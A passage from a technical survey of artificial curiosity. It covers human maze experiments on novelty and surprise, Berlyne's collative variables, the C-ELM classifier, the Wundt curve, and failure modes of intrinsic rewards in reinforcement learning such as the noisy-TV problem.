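Seven of the ten other pictures formed a path to the goal. At each of these, one disc led forward, two led to a trap and one led nowhere. The other three were the traps, where only one disc led out, back to the start of the path. Participants knew none of this. After they had found the goal five times, the researchers secretly swapped two pictures on the path, and the participants searched five more times.

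Fourteen people took part and two dropped out. The other twelve needed an average of 118 clicks in the first search, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. They needed fewer than 20 in each of the next four searches, and an average of 68 in the first search after the swap.

Xu and colleagues defined the novelty of a picture as

$$-\log \frac{C + 1}{t + 11}$$

where $C$ is the number of times the participant has met the picture, $t$ is the number of pictures seen so far and 11 is the number of pictures in the maze. Their surprise measure is proportional to $1/P$, where $P$ is the probability of the next picture given the current one and the chosen disc. It ranks events in the same order as surprisal.

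They built a learning program that uses novelty and surprise differently. Novelty acts as a reward, separate from the reward for reaching the goal. Surprise sets the learning rate, so the program revises its habits and its model of the maze faster after an unexpected picture. The researchers fitted this program and twelve others to the participants' clicks. Some of the others lacked novelty or surprise, some explored in a different way, and one clicked at random.

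The program that used both novelty and surprise fitted best, with an estimated probability of 0.99 that it was the most common description of the participants. In the first search it predicted 51% of clicks, compared with 25% for guessing. The best program that used surprisal as the reward predicted 46%, and the best that assumed untried actions were good predicted 36%. After the swap, programs without surprise did clearly worse. In the fitted program, the learning rate was 0.06 after an expected picture and more than eight times as high after a very surprising one.

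The swap resembles the case of (B, high), where a familiar thing turns up at the wrong moment. The swapped pictures were still familiar, so their novelty stayed low, but the steps to and from them became highly surprising. Xu and colleagues argue that this result matters more than the fact that novelty belongs to pictures and surprise to the steps between them. If that were the only difference, surprise would just be the novelty of a step. Their program computes novelty from the full tally, but a surprising step erases most of the old counts for that step. An expectation can therefore change sharply in one click, while a familiar picture takes a long time to become novel again.

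EEG recordings from ten participants gave some further support. The signal began to vary with novelty about 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared and with surprise after about 300.

However, the maze favoured novelty-seeking, because the pictures nearest the goal were the ones participants met least often, so anyone who sought rare pictures would move towards the goal. Xu and colleagues suggest that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead. Participants had also seen every picture before they started, so none was completely new, and the novelty formula is the surprisal of a picture under a model that ignores order. Barto and colleagues would object to calling this novelty. The experiment shows that people sought out rare pictures, but it doesn't test how they respond to pictures they have never seen.

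The sample was small, though the researchers checked that their method picks out the right program from the clicks of twelve simulated participants. In a larger study by largely the same group, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 57 people in a maze with 58 pictures and three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Fifty of the pictures formed a side area in which most clicks led to another of the fifty at random. Everyone always reached the same goal, whose value the researchers had set at random for each person, so only people who had found less than 4 francs had a reason to keep looking for a more valuable goal.

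People who had found the 2-franc goal searched the most, and they kept returning to the random area just as often in every later round. Some who already had 4 francs also kept exploring it. Lack of understanding probably doesn't explain this, because 30 of the 57 could afterwards draw the whole path to the goal. The researchers compared four programs that differed only in their reward for exploring. The one rewarded for novelty described most participants best, followed by the one rewarded for information gain. The novelty program predicted over 40% of clicks in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

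This difference between novelty and information gain is consistent with the theorem on counts, because information gain in this study concerned the steps between pictures. An agent can soon learn that the side area is random and then has little more to find out, while each of the area's fifty pictures remains rare.

The study extends the earlier claim about exploration to a maze where novelty is a poor guide. It is not an independent replication, and its comparison of rewards does not retest the claim that surprise sets the learning rate. The researchers describe their program, which has about 30 parameters, as a summary of the data and do not claim that it reproduces how people think.

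Other work gives novelty a smaller role. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences. People tended to stay where they were making more progress. Their choice of where to go next depended on both how much progress they expected there and how new the place looked. Liquin and Lombrozo go further and argue that novelty and surprise arouse curiosity because they are signs, sometimes misleading ones, that there is something useful to learn. In their research, expected learning predicted curiosity even after they controlled for novelty, surprise and uncertainty.

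These findings are compatible if the measure people use depends on what they are doing. The maze participants were looking for a hidden reward, and visiting rarely seen places is a sensible way to find one. Poli's participants had no such target, so how much they were learning was a better guide to where to spend their time.

### Berlyne on how the variables interact

Berlyne did not expect the collative variables to vary independently. Wu summarises several connections from Berlyne's 1960 book, most of them between novelty and variables outside these four.

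A novel stimulus can cause conflict if it resembles several familiar ones, because each of them evokes its own response. Suppose light A is red, B is yellow and C is orange. When C first appears, an agent that judges by colour expects both the low tone paired with A and the high tone paired with B. The smoothed table also gives each tone a probability of 1/2, but it does not record colour, so it would do the same for a blue light. The agent that judges by colour would expect both tones for the orange light but not for the blue one.

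Complexity is connected to novelty in two ways. A sequence that keeps bringing back things the organism hasn't met for a while is more varied, and so more complex over time, than one that repeats. A stimulus with many parts present at once is also more likely to be relatively novel, because its parts can combine in more ways. If the panel had ten lights that could each be on or off, there would be 1,024 patterns, and at least 924 would still be new after 100 steps. A count of whole observations would score almost every pattern as novel, but an incongruity measure based on pairs of lights could still pick out the incongruous ones.

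Complexity also raises uncertainty and conflict. There are more things a complicated figure could turn out to be, and each of its parts may prompt a different response.

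## From four numbers to one curiosity value

An agent that measures novelty, change, surprisingness and incongruity has four numbers, but its reward must be a single number. The scheme Wu developed with Chunyan Miao produces that number in two steps. First, the agent computes the stimulus intensity from one or more of these collative variables. Then it maps the intensity to curiosity, usually assuming that moderate intensity is the most attractive. For example, a film in an unknown language has a high intensity because nearly everything in it is new to the viewer, but someone who can follow none of it may lose interest within minutes.

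### Putting the scores on one scale

Counts, distances and bits have different units, so if a program adds them without rescaling, the choice of units determines which variable matters most. For the agent that watched light A with a low tone alternate with light B with a high tone, (A, low) continues the pattern, (B, high) repeats the last observation, (C, low) introduces a new light, and (A, high) pairs a familiar light with the wrong tone. The table shows four ways to combine the four scores for each observation.

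| Ninth observation | Sum in bits | Sum in nats | Mean after rescaling | Product after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, low) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| (B, high) | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| (C, low) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| (A, high) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The first sum measures change as the share of the two channels that differ, and surprisal in bits. The second uses the number of channels that differ, and nats. For the same events, (B, high) ranks above (A, low) in the first sum and below it in the second.

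For the last two columns, the program combines scores that all lie between 0 and 1. Novelty and the share of changed channels are already in this range. For surprisingness and incongruity, the program uses $1 - P$ instead of $-\log P$, so 0.585 bits becomes 0.33 and 2.585 bits becomes 0.83. But very rare events become hard to tell apart, because a probability of one in a thousand gives 0.999 and one in a million gives 0.999999.

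Dividing each score by its running standard deviation, as Burda and colleagues do with a similar quantity, keeps rare events distinct from common ones. But it magnifies a score that hardly varies, so in a quiet room where only camera noise changes the image, that noise would produce large change scores. A program can also replace each score with the share of recent stimuli that scored lower. This makes the units irrelevant, but the most interesting stimulus of a dull hour scores as high as the most interesting one of an eventful hour.

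Published formulas sometimes mix scales. Sun and colleagues' recommender system, SeCM, computes intensity as $\alpha \times \text{novelty} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{conflict}$. Conflict is high when a user's friends disagree about a product, and it cannot exceed 1. Novelty is the sum of the new product's dissimilarities to the products the user has recently rated, each multiplied by a factor that shrinks with age. If the factor is $e^{-0.1n}$ for the $n$th most recent of ten products and every dissimilarity is 0.5, novelty is 3.0, so even with $\alpha = 0.5$ it has much more influence than conflict. The sum also grows with the number of ratings, so a user who has rated nothing gets a novelty of zero for every product, although every product should be new to that user.

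Some scores can be added without rescaling because they are parts of one quantity. The surprisal of a light and the surprisal of its tone given the light add up to the surprisal of the whole observation. *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential* (Yanagisawa, 2020) splits surprisal into Bayesian surprise, which it calls perceived novelty, and the average surprisal under the new beliefs, which it calls perceived complexity. It proposes their sum as Berlyne's arousal potential. The designer has no weights to choose, but the total is only the surprisal, so it leaves out change and any memory of what the agent has encountered.

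### Sums, products and maxima

A designer doesn't have to use every variable. Wu points out that each one can arouse curiosity on its own. A program with one variable needs no weights and has only one number to inspect if the agent behaves oddly. But the agent misses whatever that variable doesn't measure, such as the order of events if the variable is novelty.

Adding the variables lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, as in Berlyne's theory of arousal potential. Macedo and Cardoso's exploring agents add an object's novelty, computed from the parts they know, to its uncertainty, the entropy of the parts they don't know. An object can therefore attract them because it is strange or because they can't see much of it.

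A product is high only if every factor is high. The word-learning robot of Ogino and colleagues multiplies its two scores, so it prefers objects that do well on both. Units don't affect the ranking, because measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every product by 100. But a single zero makes the whole product zero. For example, (B, high) gets a product of zero because nothing changed, even though it was as surprising as the new light. Badia and colleagues avoid this by keeping their lifelong factor at 1 or above.

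Taking the maximum suits cases where one oddity should be enough for a high curiosity value. Sun and colleagues describe LuckyFind, a health-news recommender that computes the negative pointwise mutual information for each pair of topics in an article and keeps the highest value. An article with one unlikely pair scores high even if its other topics are ordinary. Sun and colleagues call this score surprisingness, but it measures incongruity as defined here, because the topics occur together in the same article.

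Some models also subtract. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, in *A Curiosity Model for Artificial Agents*, simulate ghosts that wander over a floor of tiles. A ghost's curiosity about a tile it hasn't visited is

$$\text{personality} + \text{interest} - \text{arousal}$$

Personality is a fixed number between −1 and 1. Arousal has the same range, rises by 0.3 with each new stimulus and falls by 0.03 per second, so the effect of one stimulus wears off in ten seconds. For tiles the ghost already knows, the signs of personality and arousal are reversed, so an overexcited ghost tends to return to familiar ground. Arousal represents the agent's own condition, which most curiosity scores omit.

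In thirty one-minute runs, ghosts with personality values of −1, 0, 0.5 and 1 explored 2.9, 7.3, 10.2 and 22.1 tiles on average. This shows that the program works as designed, but it isn't evidence for the formula as a theory of curiosity, because the formula makes ghosts with higher values explore more.

### The Curious Extreme Learning Machine

A program can also use threshold rules instead of a total. These rules compare each variable with a limit and choose an action based on which variables pass their limits. Wu and Miao's Curious Extreme Learning Machine (C-ELM) works this way.

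C-ELM is a classifier, a program that assigns examples to classes. It builds on the extreme learning machine, a neural network with one layer of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron in C-ELM responds most strongly to inputs near its own centre. An ordinary extreme learning machine sets the parameters of its hidden neurons at random and calculates only the weights that link them to the outputs. This makes training fast, but someone has to choose the number of hidden neurons in advance. C-ELM starts with none, and after each training example it adds one, deletes one or only adjusts the weights.

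Let $g_k$ be the response of the $k$th of $K$ hidden neurons, from 0 to 1. The network has one output $\hat{y}_j$ per class and predicts the class with the highest output. The target $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and −1 for the others. The error $e_j$ is $\hat{y}_j - y_j$, clipped to between −1 and 1, except that it is zero if the output is above 1 for the true class or below −1 for another class.

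Suppose C-ELM classifies fruit. Given a pear, it outputs 0.6 for apple, 0.4 for pear and −0.7 for quince, and its four hidden neurons respond with 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. In the formulas, $t$ is the true class (pear), $w$ is the predicted class (apple), and $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the two highest outputs.

| Variable | Formula in Wu's book | Value for the pear |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | $1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k g_k$ | 0.6 |
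| Uncertainty | $1 - \frac{e_w + 1}{2}$ | 0 |
| Conflict | $1 - \frac{\lvert \hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2 \rvert}{\lvert \hat{y}_1 + \hat{y}_2 \rvert}$ if both have the same sign, otherwise 0 | 0.8 |
| Surprise | $\lvert e_t\, e_w \rvert$ if the prediction is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0.6 |

The rules are:

1. If novelty, uncertainty and surprise are all above their limits, C-ELM adds a neuron centred on the example.
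2. If surprise and conflict are above their limits and novelty is below its own, C-ELM deletes the neuron of the predicted class that responds most strongly.
3. Otherwise, C-ELM only adjusts the output weights.

A single intensity could not separate two kinds of wrong answer that need different corrections. When the example is unfamiliar, a wrong answer suggests that the network lacks knowledge, so the network adds some. When the example is familiar and two classes are nearly tied, a wrong answer suggests that the wrong class is too strong, so the network weakens it.

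The uncertainty of 0 for the pear cannot be right, since the network barely preferred apple and was wrong. The target for a wrong class is −1, so whenever a wrong class wins with a positive output, the error is above 1, the program caps it at 1, and the uncertainty is 0. A correct prediction with an output of exactly 1 gets an uncertainty of 0.5, so the network would count as less certain when it is right. The formula also depends on the true class, which should not be needed to measure how sure the network is.

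The formula probably should use the output where it has the error. The pear's uncertainty would then be $1 - (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.2$. Savitha, Suresh and Kim (2013), in *A meta-cognitive learning algorithm for an extreme learning machine classifier*, chose the same type of error, the hinge loss, because it predicts probabilities better than the mean squared error does. The choice of formula affects whether C-ELM adds a neuron. With limits of 0.5 for novelty, 0.1 for uncertainty and 0.5 for surprise, all within Wu's recommended ranges, C-ELM adds a neuron for the pear if the uncertainty is 0.2 but not if it is 0. With the printed formula and these limits, C-ELM would add a neuron after a wrong answer only if the highest output was below −0.2. Anyone who reimplements C-ELM should first check the version that Wu and Miao published in 2015.

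The deletion rule has a similar problem. Wu writes that C-ELM deletes a neuron of the predicted class, but the accompanying formula selects one of the true class, which would make the misclassification worse. Sun and colleagues restate the rule with the predicted class.

Two of the other formulas have weaknesses even when implemented as intended. Novelty averages over all neurons, so in a network of 50, an example that lies exactly on one centre and far from the rest scores 0.98, almost as if the network had never seen anything like it. Conflict is 1 both for two outputs of 0.02 and for two outputs of 0.9, although Berlyne held that conflict grows with the strength of the competing responses.

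C-ELM also leaves out Wu's second step, the curve that makes very intense examples less attractive. As a result, a mislabelled example that is novel, uncertain and surprising gets its own neuron.

Wu compared C-ELM with other classifiers on eight small data sets. The table gives the percentage of test examples that each classified correctly. McELM is Savitha and colleagues' classifier. The last column gives C-ELM's lead over McELM as a number of test examples.

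| Data set | Training examples | Test examples | ELM | McELM | C-ELM | Lead over McELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 424 | 422 | 77.01 | 81.04 | 81.99 | 4 |
| Iris | 45 | 105 | 96.19 | 98.10 | 99.05 | 1 |
| Wine | 60 | 118 | 97.46 | 98.31 | 99.15 | 1 |
| Glass | 109 | 105 | 81.31 | 82.86 | 80.95 | −2 |
| Liver disorder | 200 | 145 | 72.41 | 74.48 | 76.55 | 3 |
| PIMA | 400 | 368 | 76.63 | 80.43 | 81.25 | 3 |
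| Breast cancer | 300 | 383 | 96.36 | 97.39 | 97.65 | 1 |
| Ionosphere | 100 | 251 | 89.64 | 94.82 | 95.22 | 1 |

On glass identification, C-ELM's accuracy of 80.95% is below that of both ELM and McELM, although Wu writes that C-ELM did better than the other classifiers on all the problems. C-ELM does lead on that problem in average per-class accuracy, with 90.81% against 87.43% and 87.40%.

The leads are small, and on four data sets C-ELM got just one more test example right than McELM. Wu tuned C-ELM's settings by searching through combinations and took the other classifiers' results from Savitha and colleagues' paper, so tuning alone could explain differences of this size. C-ELM deleted neurons on only two of the eight data sets (six neurons on vehicle and eight on glass). Conflict appears only in the deletion rule, so it had no effect on the other six data sets. Wu didn't test C-ELM with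 individual variables removed, so the results don't show which ones help.

### The Wundt curve as a formula

The second step, from intensity to curiosity, usually relies on the Wundt curve. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed in the 1870s that many kinds of stimulation are pleasant at medium strength and unpleasant when too strong, and Berlyne applied the idea to curiosity. Rob Saunders and John Gero turned the curve into a formula for their design agents. It subtracts a punishment from a reward, and both are sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise from zero to a maximum:

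$$\text{curiosity}(x) = \frac{R_{max}}{1 + e^{-\rho_R (x - m_R)}} - \frac{P_{max}}{1 + e^{-\rho_P (x - m_P)}}$$

Here $x$ is the intensity, $\rho_R$ and $\rho_P$ set how steeply the sigmoids rise, and $m_R$ and $m_P$ are the midpoints, where each sigmoid reaches half its maximum. Wu calls the midpoints the minimum novelty to reward or punish, but both sigmoids are already positive at lower intensities. If the punishment starts at a higher intensity than the reward and has a higher maximum, curiosity first rises with intensity, then falls and finally becomes negative.

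The table uses maxima of 1 and 1.2, slopes of 10 and midpoints of 0.3 and 0.7. It also shows two alternatives that Oudeyer and Kaplan apply to the prediction error. The threshold version is $C_1 e^{-C_2 (x - T)^2}$, where $T$ is the threshold, here with $C_1 = 1$, $C_2 = 10$ and $T = 0.5$. The increasing version is the intensity times a constant, here 1.

| Intensity | Two sigmoids | Threshold | Increasing |
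|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.202 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.738 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.059 | 0.202 | 0.9 |

The threshold version is easier to set, but it treats boring and overwhelming stimuli alike and never gives a negative value. Two sigmoids let the designer choose whether the agent ignores or avoids very intense stimuli. If both sigmoids had a maximum of 1, curiosity at 0.9 would be 0.117, so the agent would be slightly interested instead of slightly averse.

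Saunders and Gero's agents apply the curve to the novelty score their self-organising map gives each design pattern. A random jumble of lines fits the map badly, so it scores as too novel, while a copy of an old pattern scores as too familiar. The agents are most interested in patterns in between, which are related to what they know but different from it. Saunders later put many such agents together in a simulated society, which behaved in some ways like human societies.

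A stimulus moves along the curve as the agent habituates to it. Suppose novelty starts at 1 and halves at each encounter. Curiosity on the first four encounters is then −0.14, 0.74, 0.36 and 0.14, so the agent is most interested the second time. But an agent that chooses what to look at may never reach the second encounter, because it avoids the stimulus while it is completely new. It first has to meet the stimulus by accident or get used to something similar.

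The scale of the intensity also matters more with the Wundt curve, because curiosity depends on the actual values. An increasing reward needs only the right order if the agent just picks the stimulus with the highest score. With the rescaled means from the first table, curiosity is 0.74 for (A, low), 0.61 for (B, high), 0.47 for (A, high) and 0.05 for (C, low). The new light, which had the highest intensity, is now the least attractive, and the continuing old pattern is the most attractive. If the program added the four rescaled scores instead of averaging them, every intensity would exceed 1 and every curiosity value would be negative.

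Oudeyer and Kaplan see the same difficulty in their threshold version. The engineer has to set the threshold by intuition, and a single threshold may not suit all of an agent's experience. A robot's errors in predicting its own arm may never exceed 0.1, while its errors in predicting camera images rarely fall below 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the arm would always be too boring and the images almost always too strange. Oudeyer and Kaplan think it is hard to make the threshold adjust automatically, and they favour learning progress partly because it doesn't need a threshold.

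*One Size Does Not Fit All (2019)*, a paper on recommender systems, argues that the most attractive intensity also depends on a person's experience and shifts as the person learns. SeCM therefore fits the two midpoints separately for each user. Sun and colleagues' music recommender gives each user a beta curve over novelty, which can peak anywhere between 0 and 1, or rise or fall throughout. In tests, both systems were less accurate than some methods without curiosity, but SeCM's recommendations were more varied and the music recommender matched each user's taste for novelty better.

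Most reinforcement learning agents use no curve, so rewards based on counts, prediction error or impact all increase with the score. Wu objects that these agents avoid boredom but not anxiety, which comes from stimuli too intense to learn from. This matters less in a simulator, where a strange room can't frighten an agent and becomes less novel as the agent explores it.

Some scores don't need a Wundt curve because they are already low at both extremes. Wu gives information gain as an example, since an agent gains little information from something it knows well or from pure noise. Applying the curve to such a score would be a mistake, because it would give low values to the stimuli that teach the agent most.

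### Evidence for the inverted U

Berlyne's strongest evidence is the methamphetamine experiment, because its four averages cover a range of total stimulation. The rats with the least stimulation (no drug and a familiar light) and those with the most (the drug and a novel light) pressed the bar less often than the two groups in between. Bar pressing rose and then fell as stimulation increased, but four averages are too few to locate the peak or determine the shape of the curve.

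Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tested the idea with a computed intensity, as an agent would. They showed sequences of events to seven- and eight-month-old infants and calculated each event's surprisal with a model that learned as the sequence went on. The infants were most likely to look away when the surprisal was very low or very high. Macaques likewise attended most to moderately surprising events. Both results fit the Wundt curve, but they also fit the idea that attention follows learning, since there is little to learn from very predictable or very unpredictable events. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) takes the second view, arguing that people are motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by uncertainty itself.

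Yanagisawa asked 20 students to rate the outlines of 48 butterflies for unfamiliarity, complexity and beauty. Beauty was highest when combined unfamiliarity and complexity were moderate. A curve with one bend explained 58% of the variation in average beauty, while a straight line explained less than 1%. The straight line would have done better if beauty had only risen and then levelled off, so beauty probably does fall after the peak. The peak's position is less certain, because the printed equation peaks at about 3.7 and a bell curve fitted to the same data peaks near 5. Beauty also differs from curiosity, since people found Berlyne's altered animals more interesting but less pleasing than ordinary ones.

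Other studies contradict the inverted U. In the seven experiments by Martindale and colleagues, preference mostly rose steadily with the supposed sources of arousal or followed an upright U, and a picture's meaning mattered more than its collative properties. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, found an inverted U in the average ratings of 30 people, but it came from combining one group that liked images less as they became more complex with another that liked them more. Yanagisawa's analysis also averaged over people, so it could hide a similar split.

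In the picture mazes of Xu, Modirshanechi and their colleagues, a reward that always increases with novelty described people's choices well. But the pictures were harmless and the participants were searching for a goal, so the mazes may never have been intense enough to make people turn away.

That last explanation shows why the theory is hard to refute. The two-sigmoid formula has six free parameters and can produce a rise, a fall or an inverted U over the range an experiment covers. If curiosity rises throughout, a defender can say that the stimuli were too weak to reach the peak, and if it falls throughout, that they were all too strong. Letting the peak move with each person's experience makes the theory even harder to refute. A fair test has to fix the parameters in advance, for example by fitting them to some of a person's choices and predicting the rest. Berlyne's drug experiment suggests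 another test, which is to raise a person's arousal by unrelated means, such as noise, and check whether they then prefer less novel stimuli.

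## Testing a measure and the ways it misleads an agent

An agent can collect a large intrinsic reward and still learn nothing useful, so a tester can't judge a measure by the size of the reward. Early tests relied mostly on game scores, which can be high for reasons that have little to do with the measure. It is better to log the agent's state, its action, the task's reward and the intrinsic reward at every step, since each common failure leaves its own pattern in the log. The program should log the intrinsic reward before rescaling it, because a reward divided by its own recent size looks normal even when it has almost vanished.

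### Curiosity in 54 environments

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the first large-scale test of agents whose only reward was curiosity. It covered 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two robot simulations, two-player *Pong* and two mazes. The reward was the squared error of a model that predicted features of the next observation, much as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. In most environments, the researchers used the score only to judge the agents afterwards.

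The researchers also hid the end of each episode from the agents. In *Breakout*, an agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive can reach a high score without any curiosity, so a signal that marks death reveals part of the task. Without that signal, death was just another event, but the agents still learned to avoid it because it returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

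Agents with features from the action-guessing task outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents with features from a fixed random network. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. Two curious players in *Pong* kept the ball going for so long that the emulator broke down and cycled through background colours at random.

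Burda and colleagues suggest that the scores were good because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and points tend to come together. Warehouses and kitchens are not designed this way. Random play is also an easy baseline to beat, yet in a quarter of the games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did not beat it.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a television in a maze shows one of 16 pictures at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect predictive model gives each picture a probability of 1/16, so every press has a surprisal of 4 bits. If a new room yields 8 bits on the first visit and almost nothing afterwards, a maze of nine rooms yields about 72 bits in total. The agent can get the same amount from every 18 button presses, for as long as it keeps pressing.

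The noisy-TV problem is the attraction of a curious agent to noise that teaches it nothing. It was a thought experiment until Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after a very long time. None of the games the researchers tested had shown the problem, so a good score on such games is no evidence that a measure copes with noise.

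Novelty scores have the same weakness if the television never repeats a picture. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tests random network distillation in a maze with a random layout, where the agent carries the television and can watch it at any time. Among seven selected steps of an episode, watching television brought the highest curiosity reward. The paper's own method adds a memory, so that the reward depends on how novel a surprise is. Television still brought the highest curiosity reward, but by a smaller margin, and the agent got far more reward from the task. A measure can therefore be useful even if it doesn't rank noise lowest, provided that the reward for noise isn't too large.

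A tester can find the problem in a log by grouping the steps by state and action and plotting the average intrinsic reward against the number of visits. The curve falls towards zero for something the agent can learn, but for the television it levels off, at 4 bits in the example, and the agent's visits are concentrated in one place.

Prediction error that levels off doesn't prove that the source is random. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or an observation that leaves out something important has the same effect. A tester can train a larger model on the recorded steps, and if its error keeps falling, the first model caused the plateau. Missing information is harder to rule out, because no model can learn from what wasn't recorded.

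### A reward that fades too early

Rewards based on counts or prediction errors should fall as the agent learns, but they may fall before the agent has found what it needs. Suppose a key lies beyond a junction, and the agent needs about 500 visits to the junction to pick up the key by chance. If the reward for the $N$th visit is $1/\sqrt{N}$, it is only 0.05 by the 400th visit. An agent with any less-visited corridor to explore will leave the junction too soon.

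In the log, the intrinsic reward is close to zero, the task's reward is still zero and the number of different states visited has stopped growing. If the task's reward had risen first, the vanishing intrinsic reward would be a good sign. The usual remedy for this pattern is an episodic memory like that of Badia and colleagues.

A reward can also stop guiding the agent without getting smaller. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that a bonus for prediction error lowered the score in the game *Q\*bert*. The predictor couldn't adapt quickly enough to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state received nearly the same bonus. The logged average reward is high in this case, but the reward differs little between states. Raising the weight of the bonus would not help, because an equal bonus everywhere only encourages the agent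 to stay alive.

### Features that hide too much or keep too much

Most measures compute their scores on features, so the wrong features can spoil a correct formula. Burda and colleagues list three conditions for good ones. Features should be compact, which makes them easy to predict. They should be sufficient, so that nothing important is missing. They should also be stable, because a reward that shifts while the agent trains is hard to learn from. The researchers compared four kinds:

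| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs of a fixed random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Action-guessing network | Yes | Maybe | No |

A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image into a short summary and rebuild the image from it. It keeps nearly everything in the image, including irrelevant detail such as noise.

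Pixels worked badly as features in every environment, and autoencoder features did no better than random features or features learned by guessing the agent's actions. The action-guessing features beat the random ones in only 55% of the Atari games. The difference was clearer when agents moved between *Super Mario Bros.* levels. Both kinds carried over to a level with the same colours, but only the action-guessing features carried over from a daytime level to a night-time one. Testing only on the training levels would not reveal this difference.

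If the features keep too much detail, the reward changes with something irrelevant, such as a clock on the screen. If they discard too much, the reward doesn't change when the agent does something important, such as opening a door. A tester can check for both problems before training by comparing the features of recorded observations that differ in only one respect. If the distance between features is 0.01 when only the door changes and 0.30 when only the clock changes, the agent will watch the clock. If the features are learned, the tester should repeat the check during training, because these distances may change a lot within a day.

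Well-chosen features can also make an agent less attracted to noise. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains features so that successive images lie close together. Random television pictures then all lie near one average point, which is easy to predict. The paper explains this with a thought experiment and calls the attraction to noise the "couch-potato" issue. Such features may also miss a brief event that matters, such as a warning light that flashes once.

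### A reward that drowns out the task

When an agent has both a task and curiosity, it usually maximises

$$r = e + \beta i$$

where $e$ is the task's reward, $i$ the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ a weight. Suppose an agent can walk to the goal, which pays 1 and ends the episode, or watch television for the remaining 100 steps at an intrinsic reward of 0.05 each. With $\beta = 1$, television pays 5, so the agent does better by avoiding the goal. Going to the goal pays more only if $\beta$ is below 0.2. The break-even weight falls as episodes get longer, so a value that works on short tasks may fail on long ones.

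When a measure misleads an agent, the intrinsic reward per episode stays high in the log while the task reward falls or stays below that of an agent without curiosity. The clearest case is an agent that has reached the goal many times and then stops going there. Without an agent that lacks curiosity to compare against, a tester could easily mistake a mediocre score for the best the agent can do.

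Burda and colleagues weighted the curiosity bonus at 0.01 and the task reward at 1, without tuning, and this improved the score in four of the five sparse-reward Atari games they tried. When task rewards are frequent, a curiosity bonus can hurt performance, as Badia and colleagues found in *Pong*. A designer can avoid this conflict between the two rewards by training a separate policy or model on the task alone.

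### Learning progress

An agent rewarded for prediction error gains more when its predictions are worse. Learning progress instead rewards a reduction in that error, so a source that stays unpredictable should yield no reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe two ways to compute learning progress.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who proposed several early forms of artificial curiosity, compared the error before and after learning in 1991. The program does the following at each step:

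1. The predictive model makes a prediction, and the program records its error $E$ on what then happens.
2. The program trains the model on that observation.
3. The updated model makes a prediction for the same situation again, and the program records the new error $E'$ on the same outcome.
4. The reward is $E - E'$.

For example, if the model predicts 0.5, the outcome is 0.9 and the updated model predicts 0.7, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the reward is the decrease, 0.2. This requires one more prediction per observation. The program also has to update the model on single observations, whereas neural networks usually train on large batches.

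An agent rewarded for how much each update reduces its error on the outcome it just saw can still be drawn to noise. Suppose a television shows +1 or −1 at random, and the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each outcome. The prediction stays near 0, so the error is about 1 before each update and 0.9 after it. The agent gets a reward of about 0.1 every time, although it has learned nothing about the next picture. The reward disappears only if the model also learns to make smaller updates for the television.

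The second version, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, compares average errors over a longer time. A naive form of this comparison creates another problem. Suppose a robot first tries to predict how a leaf moves in the wind, with an average error of 0.8, then turns to a white wall and predicts that its colour won't change, with an error of 0. The average error has fallen by 0.8, so the robot gets a large reward for turning its head. It can get this reward again each time it looks back at the leaf and then returns to the wall.

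To prevent this, the program sorts similar situations into regions and compares errors only within a region. The reward in region $R$ is

$$\langle E_R(t - \theta) \rangle - \langle E_R(t) \rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the last few predictions in that region, and $\theta$ is how far back the program looks. The robot adjusts the number of regions and their boundaries as it gains experience.

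| Region | Average error earlier | Average error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf in the wind | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| White wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's own arm | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

An agent with a prediction-error reward would watch the leaf, and one with this reward would practise with its arm.

The main drawback is the time needed to get a reliable reading. If the errors on the leaf vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two separate averages of 25 errors has a standard deviation of about 0.085, more than half of the real progress on the arm. Averages of 100 errors reduce this to about 0.042, but the robot then needs 200 predictions in a region before it gets its first reading. The program must also store errors for every region, and there may be many.

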